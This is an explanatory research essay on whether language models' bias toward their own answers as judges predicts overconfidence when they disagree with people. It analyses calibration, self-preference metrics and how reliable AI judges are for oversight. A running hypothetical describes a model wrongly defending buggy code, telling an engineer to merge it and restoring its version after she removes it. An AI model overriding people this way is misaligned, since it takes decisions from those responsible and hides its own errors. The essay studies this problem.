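# Does a language model's self-preference as a judge predict overconfidence when it disagrees with people?

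## What is the question, and what would count as a yes?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, grade text as well as write it. Developers use them to rank competing models, score benchmark answers and provide feedback for training other models, because a model can read answers far faster than a person can. A model used this way is called a judge. Judges often favor their own output over another model's, a tendency researchers call self-preference.

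Models also disagree with people. When a user objects to an answer, the model must keep, soften or drop it. Sometimes a model gives way to a mistaken user more than the evidence warrants, which is sycophancy, and sometimes it keeps a wrong answer with great confidence. The question is whether a model's self-preference as a judge predicts the second failure, in which the model sincerely but wrongly believes that its own conclusion should prevail over a person's.

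Suppose a model writes a function that groups a company's invoices into pairs, but the function loses the last invoice when the total is odd. Another model writes a version that handles odd totals correctly. The first model judges both versions without names attached and picks its own. Later, an engineer tells the same model that its function drops invoices. The model answers that the function is correct and she should merge it.

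The grading error might predict the error in the argument with the engineer, since both concern the same code and favor the model's own work. They could also have little to do with each other. A judge compares two texts it can see, while a model in a dispute has to weigh its answer against the word of someone who may have information it lacks.

### Measuring the two behaviors

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard grading test, in which a judge sees a question and two anonymous answers, one of them its own, and picks a winner or calls a tie. Because judges are sensitive to the order of the answers, the paper runs every comparison twice with the order swapped and counts two contradictory verdicts as a tie. The judge's self-preference ratio is the share of comparisons that its own answer wins.

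That ratio means little by itself, since a good model should win often. Chen and colleagues therefore used problems with known answers (math, multiple-choice knowledge and code) and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. Self-preference is legitimate when the judge's own answer is right and illegitimate, or "harmful" in their terms, when it is wrong, as in the invoice example. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, chose its own wrong answer over a right one 86% of the time on math problems and 73% on the knowledge questions. Researchers dispute how much of this is bias toward the self. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* attributes much of it to judges that cannot do the task, and finds the signature of true self-preference missing in 89.6% of reported cases.

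In the dispute with the engineer, the relevant quantity is the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its answer being right. Researchers can ask the model to state this probability or compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) computed it in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They had the model choose between two answers to questions such as the latitude of a city, and measured the probability of "a" against "b" at the point where the model names its choice.

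A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* gives an example from a Pictionary test. Google's Gemini predicted that it would get about 10 of 20 sketches right, got fewer than one, and afterwards estimated its score at 14.4.

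The usual summary measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. An underconfident model and an overconfident one can therefore score the same, so measuring overconfidence requires the signed gaps. Both versions need many answers. A single wrong answer given with 95% confidence is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated model gets one in twenty such answers wrong.

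### How confident should the model be after the objection?

Overconfidence in a disagreement needs its own benchmark, because the objection is itself evidence. Take a yes/no question, such as whether the function is correct. Say the model is right on 80% of such questions and the engineer on 70%, and that their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions the model gets 80 right, and the engineer contradicts it wrongly on 30% of those, which makes 24. On the 20 that the model gets wrong she contradicts it rightly 70% of the time, which makes 14. So they disagree 38 times and the model is right in 24 of them:

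0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

The model should still keep its answer, but with 63% confidence. If it reports 95%, it is overconfident by 32 percentage points. The appropriate confidence falls quickly as the person becomes more accurate.

| The person is right | Warranted confidence of a model that is right 80% of the time | Overconfidence if the model says 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 15 points |
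| 60% | 73% | 22 points |
| 70% | 63% | 32 points |
| 80% | 50% | 45 points |
| 85% | 41% | 54 points |
| 95% | 17% | 78 points |

Under these assumptions, the model should keep its answer when it is more accurate than the person and yield otherwise. It should yield to a person who is right 85% of the time.

A model can be well calibrated on an ordinary test and still be overconfident when it disagrees with people. If a model gives 80% confidence to every answer and 80% of its answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated overall. But if its confidence stays at 80% after the engineer objects, it is overconfident by 17 points on the questions where they disagree. It is also underconfident where they agree, because agreement should raise its confidence to about 90%.

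Kumaran and colleagues call this calculation the "ideal observer". They invented an adviser, described in the prompts as another language model with a stated accuracy, which they could set anywhere between 50% and 100%. They then compared the model's final confidence with the confidence that Bayes' rule gives. Beforehand, they rescaled the model's raw probabilities to fit the model's own accuracy, so the comparison separates how the model updates from how overconfident it was at the start. Unlike the adviser's advice, an engineer's objection comes from a person and has no stated accuracy.

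That last difference probably matters. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) attributed the same wrong answers either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. The source had the larger effect in most of the eight models. A result about advice from a machine or a document may therefore not carry over to a person who objects.

The engineer's and the model's errors may also not be independent. Suppose the engineer learned the programming library from the same faulty manual that the model absorbed in training, so that both are wrong on 12 questions in 100, where independence would give 6. They then disagree less often, on 26 questions, and the model is right on 18 of those, or 69%. Shared errors increase the confidence warranted in whichever party is more accurate, here the model, when the two disagree. They also make agreement weaker evidence,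 because the two are right 84% of the time when they agree instead of 90%.

A model also shares errors with itself, which is likely the more important case for this question. Suppose the model rereads its function before answering the engineer and finds nothing wrong. If it counts the rereading as an independent opinion that is right 80% of the time, its confidence rises to 94%, and the engineer's objection lowers it only to 87%. If the rereading just repeats the original mistake, it adds no evidence, and the right confidence after the objection is still 63%. Double counting alone can therefore produce 24 points of overconfidence, even if the model has no attachment to the answer as its own. Asking a different model may help less than one would hope, because models make overlapping mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* measures that overlap and finds that judges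 give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

Private information on the person's side should instead lower the model's confidence. The 70% is the engineer's average accuracy, which may not apply to this objection. If she has run the function and counted the invoices, her chance of being right is perhaps 95%, and the model's confidence in its own answer should fall to 17%. The model cannot see her screen, so it has to judge from what she tells it and how sure she sounds. How sure she sounds is some evidence that she is right. In *ChatBench* (2025), people answering without help from a model were right more often on the questions where they reported more confidence.

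A bare "no, that's wrong" from an ordinary user seems to be weaker evidence than the engineer's independent answer. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) examines conversations in which an assistant had disputed a user's claim. Real users pushed back 19.3% of the time when a language model labeled the assistant right, and 23.8% when it labeled the assistant wrong. At those rates, a model that starts at 80% confidence should drop to about 76% after pushback. On a smaller sample labeled by Claude Opus 5.5, the rates were 14% and 27%, which would justify a drop to about 67%. The analysis was exploratory and the two labelers agreed only moderately, so these figures are rough, but both are above the 63% justified by the engineer's answer. How far a model should move depends on who is objecting and on what grounds, and a study that ignores this will mistake some justified persistence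 for overconfidence.

### Confident, unyielding, or claiming the last word

"Overconfident when it disagrees with people" covers three outcomes that can occur separately. The first is excessive confidence, as when the model is 95% confident but should be 63% confident. The second is refusing to yield in conversation, as when the engineer objects and the model repeats that the function is correct. The third and most serious is claiming that its conclusion should prevail, as when the model tells her to merge the code despite her objection, or restores its version after she has removed it.

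A model's confidence does not determine whether it defers. It could be 95% confident in its answer and still rewrite the function as the engineer asked, because the code is hers, or it could be 55% confident and stubbornly repeat itself. Being right also does not settle who should decide. Even when 63% confidence is fully warranted, the model is wrong in more than a third of such disputes, and the engineer is responsible for lost invoices. A model makes an unwarranted override when it insists or acts on its own conclusion against a person and the evidence does not favor that conclusion. Separate tests are needed to determine whether a model that does this sincerely believes it is right.

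The best evidence that these outcomes don't always occur together comes from Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*. They had 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and several small open models, answer 210 questions, then challenged the answers with scripted objections ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". The models kept their original claim in 65% of the 32,340 replies. In 75% they treated themselves as the authority instead of deferring to an outside expert or the user. In 85% they took a tone that validated the user, with an apology, praise or agreement.

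Those totals imply that the layers often didn't match. At least half of all replies must have validated the user while keeping the claim, and at least a tenth must have kept authority while changing the claim. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim. So we can't reliably infer from a polite reply that the model yielded, or from a firm claim that it thinks it should have the last word.

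Two cautions apply to these numbers. Llama 3.3 70B labeled the replies and was also one of the 14 models, so it graded its own conversations, although a different judge reproduced the overall pattern. More importantly, about 96% of the answers to factual questions were right to begin with, and the scripts objected to right and wrong answers alike. The models were therefore mostly right to keep their answers on those questions, so we can't infer overconfidence from the persistence the study describes.

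### Three things "predicts" can mean

The claim across models is that those with more self-preference are also more overconfident when they disagree with people. A buyer or regulator would want this to hold, because they could then rank models by a grading test and expect roughly the same ranking in disputes. The answer would be yes if illegitimate self-preference correlated, over a good number of models, with confidence above the benchmark.

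Differences in ability alone could produce a correlation between self-preference and overconfidence across models. Among the 11 models that Chen and colleagues tested as judges, the self-preference ratio rose with skill at the task, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82. Illegitimate self-preference also rose with skill, most clearly on math and factual knowledge. If more capable models also argue more firmly, the two measures will correlate across models even if neither affects the other. The sample is also small, especially since five of the 11 models are different sizes of Qwen2.5.

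Within a single model the claim is about items: the wrong answers that a model favors as a judge are the ones it wrongly defends against a person. An engineer could use this directly. She would run the grading test on the model's own solutions and distrust its defense of the ones it favors for no good reason. (With live work nobody yet knows which solution is right, so the link would first have to be established on problems with known answers.)

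A relationship across models does not imply one within a model. Suppose model A favors its own wrong answer on 80 of 100 problems and defends it on 60, while model B favors its own on 40 and defends it on 30. The model with more self-preference also defends more wrong answers. But if A defends 48 of the 80 answers it favors and 12 of the 20 it doesn't, the rate is 60% in both groups, so knowing which answers A favors doesn't help predict which it will defend.

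Alnasser and colleagues' data show a gap of this kind between two other measures. Persistence with a claim and retention of authority correlate at 0.88 when averaged by model. In individual replies, the labels for claim, authority and evidence are only moderately associated (0.30 to 0.36, where 1 is perfect association). The comparison is loose because the statistics differ and averages are less noisy than single replies, but it is still a good reason not to infer how a model will behave in a single conversation from a ranking of models.

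The within-model claim can be confounded because some wrong answers look right. A model will favor such an answer as a judge and defend it against an engineer, and would do both just as readily if another model had written it. The evaluator quality baseline controls for this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's equally wrong one. If the model defends the other model's function as firmly as its own, the grading test may still predict how it behaves in the dispute, but self-preference isn't the reason.

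The most demanding claim is that self-preference and overconfidence share a cause inside the model, so that changing one changes the other. If so, training self-preference out of a judge should also make it less overconfident in disputes with people. Testing this takes an intervention. Kumar and Chopra carried one out on two related behaviors, deferring to a source and deferring to a user, which look like a single weakness from outside. For each behavior, they found an associated direction in the model's internal activity and removed it. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source direction cut agreement with a wrong source by 70 percentage points and agreement with a wrong user by 17. Removing the user direction cut agreement with the user by 42 points and with the source by 11. The two kinds of deference therefore overlap a little but are mostly separate. The same could be true of self-preference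 and overconfidence in disputes, and a modest correlation between them would not reveal that they were mostly separate.

### Why a prediction would be worth having

Grading tests take little human labor. Chen and colleagues' comparison used 500 math problems, 11 judges, seven opponents and both orders, for a total of 77,000 verdicts. No person has to read any of them because the answers are known.

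Disputes are harder to find. Alnasser and colleagues checked 980 initial answers to factual questions, and only about 33 to 44 were wrong, roughly three per model. Only those wrong answers can show whether a model wrongly refuses to change its answer. An override in the full sense also requires a task in which the model can act, a person who objects for a reason, and a record of who was right.

Simulated users are cheaper than real ones, but their pushback can be far more informative. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, the language model that played the user pushed back 21.1% of the time when the assistant's objection was right and 48.8% of the time when it was wrong. By the arithmetic above, pushback from this simulated user should lower the assistant's confidence in its objection from 80% to 63%, whereas pushback from a real user should lower it only to 76%. A model that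 has learned to discount ordinary pushback would therefore look overconfident against this simulated user.

User complaints are another source of evidence. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user reports about failures of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), classifies 3.6% of the reports as unwarranted certainty, 1.4% as deferring to the user despite the evidence, and 0.5% as rating one's own output too highly. These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents behave this way, and users rarely see an agent grade its own work. They also can't show whether the same agents both overrate their own work and express unwarranted certainty.

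Simple tests do not always predict how a model behaves in more complex tasks. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) cites research on gender bias in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs in a word-matching task but did not systematically favor men when selecting candidates for those jobs.

### Has anyone claimed this?

Apparently nobody has stated the full claim that a judge's self-preference predicts a sincere but mistaken belief that it should prevail over a person. Two searches of preprints and two of the wider web did not find it, but four searches are not many, and they may have missed it.

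Several authors come close to this question. Feng (2025), one of Chen's coauthors, lists self-preference among the safety risks when people and AI systems work as a team, though his slides, *Self-Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, define it as a bias of judges. Lehr and colleagues suggest that future models might carry "an inherent bias toward their own operation" into their tasks, but leave this as an open question. By self-preference they mean that models attached pleasant words to their own names and companies, which is different from self-preference as a judge. Older work on judges mentions self-preference and overconfidence but doesn't connect them. For example, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) lists overconfidence and self-enhancement as separate biases of the same judges.

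Chen and colleagues come closest to claiming this link. They found that illegitimate self-preference rises with ability, and they conclude that capable models are "more confident in their own responses, even when they are wrong", which they call overconfidence and a potential safety problem. But they measured verdicts, not confidence, and every competing answer came from another model. A judge can pick its own answer whether it is 51% or 99% confident in that choice. To apply their result to the engineer's case, we would have to infer that a model that chooses its own answer is also too sure of it, and that a model that favors its answer over another model's will also keep its answer when a person disagrees. Both inferences assume that the verdicts reflect a preference for the model's own work.

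## How much of judges' self-preference is bias?

A judge's win rate for its own answers reflects their quality as well as any bias, and it can even suggest the opposite of the judge's actual bias. In *Beyond the Surface* (Zhi-Yuan Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each answered 500 open-ended requests from the AlpacaEval collection, then judged the pairs of answers. Qwen picked its own answer 52.3% of the time, while Llama picked Qwen's 50.0% of the time, so Qwen appears to favor itself a little. But three models that had written neither answer preferred Qwen's in 54.5% of the pairs. If they are right, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, and Llama favored itself by 4.5 points.

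Measuring bias therefore takes some independent account of which answer is better. Researchers have used answer keys, uninvolved models and people.

### Answer keys

Chen and colleagues used problems with known answers to test judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, all released in 2024, against opponents ranging from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o.

Most of the measured self-preference was deserved. When exactly one of two math answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B or Llama-3.3-70B picked its own, that answer was correct 97% of the time for each model. On knowledge questions and coding, the figures were between 81% and 89%. Models that solved more problems also judged answers better, with correlations of 0.80 on math, 0.71 on knowledge and 0.90 on coding.

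The same Qwen model also chose its own wrong math answer over a right one 86% of the time. This can happen even when most of its votes for itself are correct, because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose there are 400 pairs with exactly one right answer, and the judge wrote the right one in 380 of them. If it picks its own answer in 370 of those 380, and in 17 of the 20 where it was wrong, then 96% of its votes for itself are correct, yet it still picks its own answer 85% of the time when that answer is wrong.

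The 86% is uncertain, though, because it is an unweighted average over seven opponents, some of which probably contributed very few problems. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer every time against five of them, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, the two it beat least often. Weak models rarely solve a problem that Qwen gets wrong, so the five 100% rates probably rest on very few problems each. The 100% rate against Phi-3.5 also conflicts with another of the paper's tables, in which Qwen's answer was right every time Qwen picked it over Phi-3.5's. By the paper's definitions, those two figures can't describe the same verdicts, so the two calculations probably treated ties differently. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reran the test with the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts and found a rate of 54%, based on only 20 wrong answers.

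### Gold judgments

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* uses the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as its "gold judgment". It measures self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judgment gives them. It computes this difference, called the DBG score, for helpfulness, truthfulness and German-to-English translation.

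The reasoning behind the score is a small model of how a judge chooses. Let δ be how much better the judge's own answer is than its rival, and b the judge's bias toward its own answer. The chance that it picks its own is σ(δ + b), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick the same answer with probability σ(δ). So:

DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

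The same bias produces different DBG scores depending on how close the contest is. A b of 0.5 adds 12 points when the two answers are equally good, but under 2 points when the judge's own answer would win 95% of the time without the bias. It is therefore only fair to compare DBG scores between judges whose contests are similarly close.

The gold judges match people fairly well on average but much less well on any single pair. On 100 requests, human annotators preferred the larger of two Llama models 63% of the time, and the gold judges preferred it 66% of the time. The two groups agreed on 74 of the 100 pairs, whereas two graders picking at random with those win rates would agree on about 54. People would therefore have preferred some of the answers that these studies count as "worse".

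*Beyond the Surface* concludes that larger models are less biased. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B only 2.1. I don't think the first score measures self-preference at all, because a judge that picked winners at random could get the same score. It would award itself half of the contests, so if its answers deserved to win 8% of them, its DBG score would be 42.

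The rerun in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* supports this reading. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the worse answer a 49.8% chance of being the better one when it had written that answer itself, and a 50.0% chance when another model had written it. Gold judgments correct for the quality of the answers but not for the quality of the judge.

### Two errors that cancel

Even for a competent judge, a net score can hide a lot. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* splits it into parts, using three quantities. Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. LSP (legitimate self-preference) is how often the judge picks its own answer in those cases. ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is worse. The judge's total win rate for itself is Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP, and subtracting the share it deserved, Acc, gives:

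Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The left-hand product covers cases where the judge prefers its own output even though that output isn't better, and the right-hand product covers cases where its own output is better but the judge doesn't prefer it.

For example, a judge might have Acc = 0.6, LSP = 0.8 and ILSP = 0.4. Out of 100 comparisons, its own answer is better in 60, and it picks that answer in 48 of them. Its answer is worse in the other 40, and it picks that answer in 16 of them. In total it picks its own answer 64 times, when that answer is better 60 times, so its net bias is only 0.04. But it still picks its own answer in 40% of the comparisons where that answer is worse.

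Real judges also make errors in both directions that partly cancel out. The gold judges preferred Qwen2.5-32B's answer to Llama-3.1-70B's on 60.2% of the AlpacaEval requests, and Qwen preferred its own on 62.8%, a net score of 2.6 points. But the rerun put Qwen's ILSP at 22.3%. Together, these figures imply that Qwen wrongly chose its own answer on about 9% of all requests and wrongly rejected it on about 6%. These estimates are approximate because the two papers count votes slightly differently. Qwen2.5-14B had a net score of 2.1 points and an ILSP of 24.9%.

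ILSP is the part that matters for wrongly overruling someone. When the engineer is right that the function drops invoices, the model's answer is the worse one, and the model wrongly overrules the engineer if it backs that answer anyway. A model that often undervalues its good answers will have a low net bias, but it can still back a wrong answer against an engineer who has found a real bug. It may also give up correct answers too easily, which is a separate problem.

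### Swapping in another model's mistake

A high ILSP may just mean that the judge can't tell that its answer is wrong. This is quite plausible, since ILSP by definition covers only problems that the judge answered incorrectly. The evaluator quality baseline tests for this.

1. Collect the problems on which the judge's answer lost to a reference model's answer, according to the answer key or the gold judges.
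2. Ask the judge to compare those two answers in both orders, and average the probability it gives to its own.
3. Find other models whose answers to the same problem also lost to the same reference answer.
4. Have the judge compare each of those losing answers with the reference answer, and average the probabilities it gives them.
5. Subtract the result of step 4 from the result of step 2, problem by problem, and test whether the average difference is above zero.

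The paper's test covered 16 models and nine datasets, in 54 combinations of judge and dataset. Excluding news summaries, judges gave an average probability of 39% to their own worse answers and 34% to other models' worse answers.

 

So the surplus that goes with authorship is about 5 points.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reports its main result inconsistently. According to the abstract, 51% of earlier findings stay statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass". The introduction instead attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, and the lay summary describes true self-preference as absent in 89.6% of reported instances.

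The results table supports the introduction. For each combination, it lists the fraction of the original ILSP that disappears once the baseline is subtracted. These fractions average 89.6% without the four combinations on news summaries and 93.5% with them. The 89.6% is therefore the average size of the reduction, not the share of judges that show no self-preference. Of the 54 combinations, 28 (52%) keep a significant surplus, compared with about three expected by chance alone. Another 21 (39%, though the introduction gives 44%) show no surplus or a negative one.

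Here are the surpluses, in percentage points, for the 11 judges that took the tests with answer keys. An asterisk marks a result significant at the 5% level.

| Judge | Math | Knowledge | Coding | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.5 | 2.8* | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 | 10.3* | 6.6* | 4.9* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 | 12.9* | 6.9* | 9.2* |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4* | 17.1* | 0.5 | 11.9* |
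| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.0* | 19.3* | 10.3* | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.1 | −12.6 | −0.3 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 | 0.3 | 1.0* | 6.8* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −2.1 | 7.3* | 6.5* | not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 | 23.3* | 9.0* | not tested |
| Gemma-2-9B | −1.6 | −5.9 | 0.0 | 22.9* |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.4 | 0.9 | 8.4* | not tested |

The knowledge questions show real bias most clearly. Qwen2.5-14B, 32B and 72B and Llama-3.3-70B gave their own wrong answers a probability between 60% and 68%, compared with 42% to 51% for another model's wrong answers.

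These judges may prefer their own versions only because they agree with the final answers. For example, if the judge wrongly answered B on a multiple-choice question and the other model wrongly answered C, the judge may still believe B. To check this, the paper kept only substitutes that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, so that little but the reasoning and wording differed. Averaged over math, knowledge and coding, Llama-3.3-70B still favored its own version by 13 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 12 and Qwen2.5-72B by 8. The other eight judges did not favor their own versions. So at least three models seem to favor their own text for more than its conclusion, possibly because they recognize it or because it seems familiar.

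The matching has a weakness on subjective tasks because it ensures that both answers lost to the same reference, but not that they lost by similar margins. This could explain the odd results on news summaries, where GPT-4 scored its own losing summaries 18 to 23 points lower than those from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, which may just have been better. For such tasks, the paper suggests grading against detailed rubrics instead of recording only which answer won.

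### Do stronger models show less of it?

Larger models have lower net scores in *Beyond the Surface*, but in the table above they tend to have larger surpluses. On knowledge questions, the surplus rises from about 3 points to 19 as the Qwen models grow from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and from −13 to 23 as the Llama models grow. But on math, the Llama models show no surplus at any size.

These results are compatible. A small judge that guesses has a high net score and no surplus. A large judge grades well overall, so its net score is low, but it leans toward its own answer on the few problems it gets wrong. Increasing a model's size mostly reduces the number of such problems. In the rerun, Qwen2.5-3B got 71 of the math problems wrong and backed its own answer 48% of the time, or on about 34 problems. Qwen2.5-72B got 20 wrong and backed itself 54% of the time, or on about 11. An engineer using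 the larger model will see fewer wrong answers, but she can't expect the model to be more likely to reject any given one.

Human scores give a similar picture for some of the stronger commercial models of 2024. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models and had both people and the same nine models score them against a shared rubric with up to six criteria, such as completeness and factual correctness. They then fitted a regression that, in simplified form, is:

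judge's score = judge's leniency + sensitivity × human score + bonus for own answers + bonus for the same model family

The estimates of self-preference account for differences in judges' leniency and sensitivity, so a judge that is generous to everyone, or that scores at random, isn't counted as favoring its own answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did favor their own answers, while the older Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially on faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favored other models of their own family.

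These bonuses are small, around 0.02 when most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, but they are about as large as the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they could change which of the two ranks first. A shared rubric therefore did not remove self-preference, at least for these judges. The human scores are also uncertain. All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement was low after correcting for chance (0.28, where 1 is perfect).

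Newer judges also reason before giving a verdict, unlike most of those tested here. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning helped considerably. Qwen2.5-14B chose its own wrong math answer 59.5% of the time when it answered at once and 27.0% when it reasoned first. Measured against the baseline, the benefit is much less consistent. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-14B's surplus on math rose from −3 points to 18, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 9 to 19. On knowledge questions, the surplus fell for all five judges that *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* retested. The comparison is rough because the two runs used very different numbers of examples, but reasoning doesn't reliably remove the part of the error that depends on authorship.

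None of these four studies tested a 2026 frontier model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* appeared in 2026, but its newest judge is Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model, which kept a surplus of 6.5 points on reading comprehension. The rising surplus within the Qwen and Llama families is only weak evidence that newer models still have one, because developers have changed their training methods as well as the size of their models.

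### What this does to the conjecture

Much of what earlier studies recorded as self-preference may be ordinary difficulty in judging hard problems. If so, a correlation between self-preference and overconfidence in disputes would be easier to find but harder to interpret. Even if self-preference in grading does predict that overconfidence, how often the model gets this kind of problem wrong is a much simpler measure and might predict it just as well.

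The choice of measure also changes which models look worst. On coding, Qwen2.5-3B had the highest ILSP of the 11 judges (50%) but no surplus, while Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lower ILSPs (26%) and the largest surplus. Studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether self-preference goes with overconfidence, depending on which measure they use to rank models.

However, the baseline may remove confident errors as well as harmless guesses. A judge can pick another model's wrong answer because it is unsure or because it is confident in the same error. An average probability of 50% can come from a judge that is undecided on every problem, or from one that is certain on every problem and wrong on half of them. The paper tried to address this by measuring how decisive the votes were, and found that decisiveness on a judge's own wrong answers correlated at 0.85 with decisiveness on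 other models' wrong answers. This suggests that a judge's certainty depends more on the problem than on who wrote the answer, but it doesn't show how certain the judge was. A judge that gives a wrong answer a probability of 90% no matter who wrote it has a surplus of zero, and it could still be very hard for the engineer to convince.

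## What causes self-preference, and would the cause act in a disagreement?

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical answers that included their own, and each placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. This gap can arise because a judge favors an answer for being its own, or because it misses a mistake that the other judges notice. These causes would lead the judge to respond differently once an engineer objects, so whether self-preference carries over from grading to disputes depends on its cause.

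### Recognizing its own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tests whether judges favor their own text because they recognize it. The paper uses "recognize" to mean only that a model can tell its own text from other text, and doesn't claim that the model has any notion of itself. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 2 7B summarized 2,000 news articles. Each model then saw pairs of summaries and was asked, separately, which one it had written and which one was better. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the two stronger models.

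Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognize their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly in line with recognition. Before this training, when GPT-3.5 was more confident that it had written a summary, it also tended to be more confident that the summary was better. Across individual pairs, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.4 (0 means no relation, 1 means the same order throughout).

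This doesn't prove that recognition causes preference, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. Training also made the judges more decisive, which could by itself push both scores away from 50%. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same linear trend. In individual pairs, preference could instead cause recognition, if a model claims a summary as its own because it rates the summary highly. The experiment also had no independent measure of quality. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* added one to a rerun on the same news datasets, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 showed a preference for its own summaries beyond what their quality explained.

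Newer evidence comes from Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their judges, twelve models from 2025, checked answers against yes/no requirements, such as whether a program passes a particular test. The main measure is a ratio:

how often a judge wrongly passes its own failures / how often it wrongly passes unrelated models' failures

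For nine open models judging code, the self-preference ratio (where 1 means no self-preference) was 1.88 on programs that the judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 on its own programs that it didn't identify. On instruction-following, the difference was small (1.16 against 1.09). The code result fits well with the idea that judges favor their own work because they recognize it, but a judge might also be more likely both to identify a program as its own and to pass it if the program looks right.

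In the dispute with the engineer, the conversation already marks the function as the model's own reply, so the model doesn't have to recognize it. If recognition causes the preference, it should have its full effect there, even in a model that is bad at recognizing its text. The blind grading test would then be a poor predictor of overconfidence in the dispute. A model like Llama 2 could look impartial as a judge because it can't tell which answer is its own, then defend its answer with too much confidence in a conversation that labels the answer as its own.

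### Familiar wording

A simpler explanation is that judges favor text they could easily have written. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested it with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. A language model gives a probability to each next word in light of the words before it (strictly to each token, which may be part of a word). If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the i-th of N words, then:

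perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A text has higher perplexity for a model when the model assigns its words lower probabilities. The perplexity is 2 if every word has a probability of 1/2, and 20 if every word has a probability of 1/20. A model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it.

Wataoka and colleagues measured self-preference in eight judges, using conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models. GPT-4 showed the most self-preference. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other model's, it agreed 42.5% of the time. In one disagreement, the request was to list blue items. GPT-4 preferred its own list, which opened with a remark that GPT-4 couldn't see the user's surroundings, while people preferred GPT-3.5's plain list.

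The study compared the choices of six open models as judges, mostly models from 2023, with the perplexity of each answer. Four of the six favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For those four, it made little difference at equal perplexity whether the judge or another model had written the answer. This suggests that apparent self-preference is a preference for predictable text.

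This account has gaps. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the most biased judge. One of the four models that fit the pattern, an OpenAssistant model with 12 billion parameters, slightly underrated its own answers, even though it favored predictable text and its own text was more predictable to it than other models' text. Perplexity also didn't explain all of the bias in newer models. Pombal and colleagues compared answers within the quarter that had the lowest perplexity for each judge. The self-preference ratio was still 1.48 on code, though it was close to 1 on medical answers and instruction-following.

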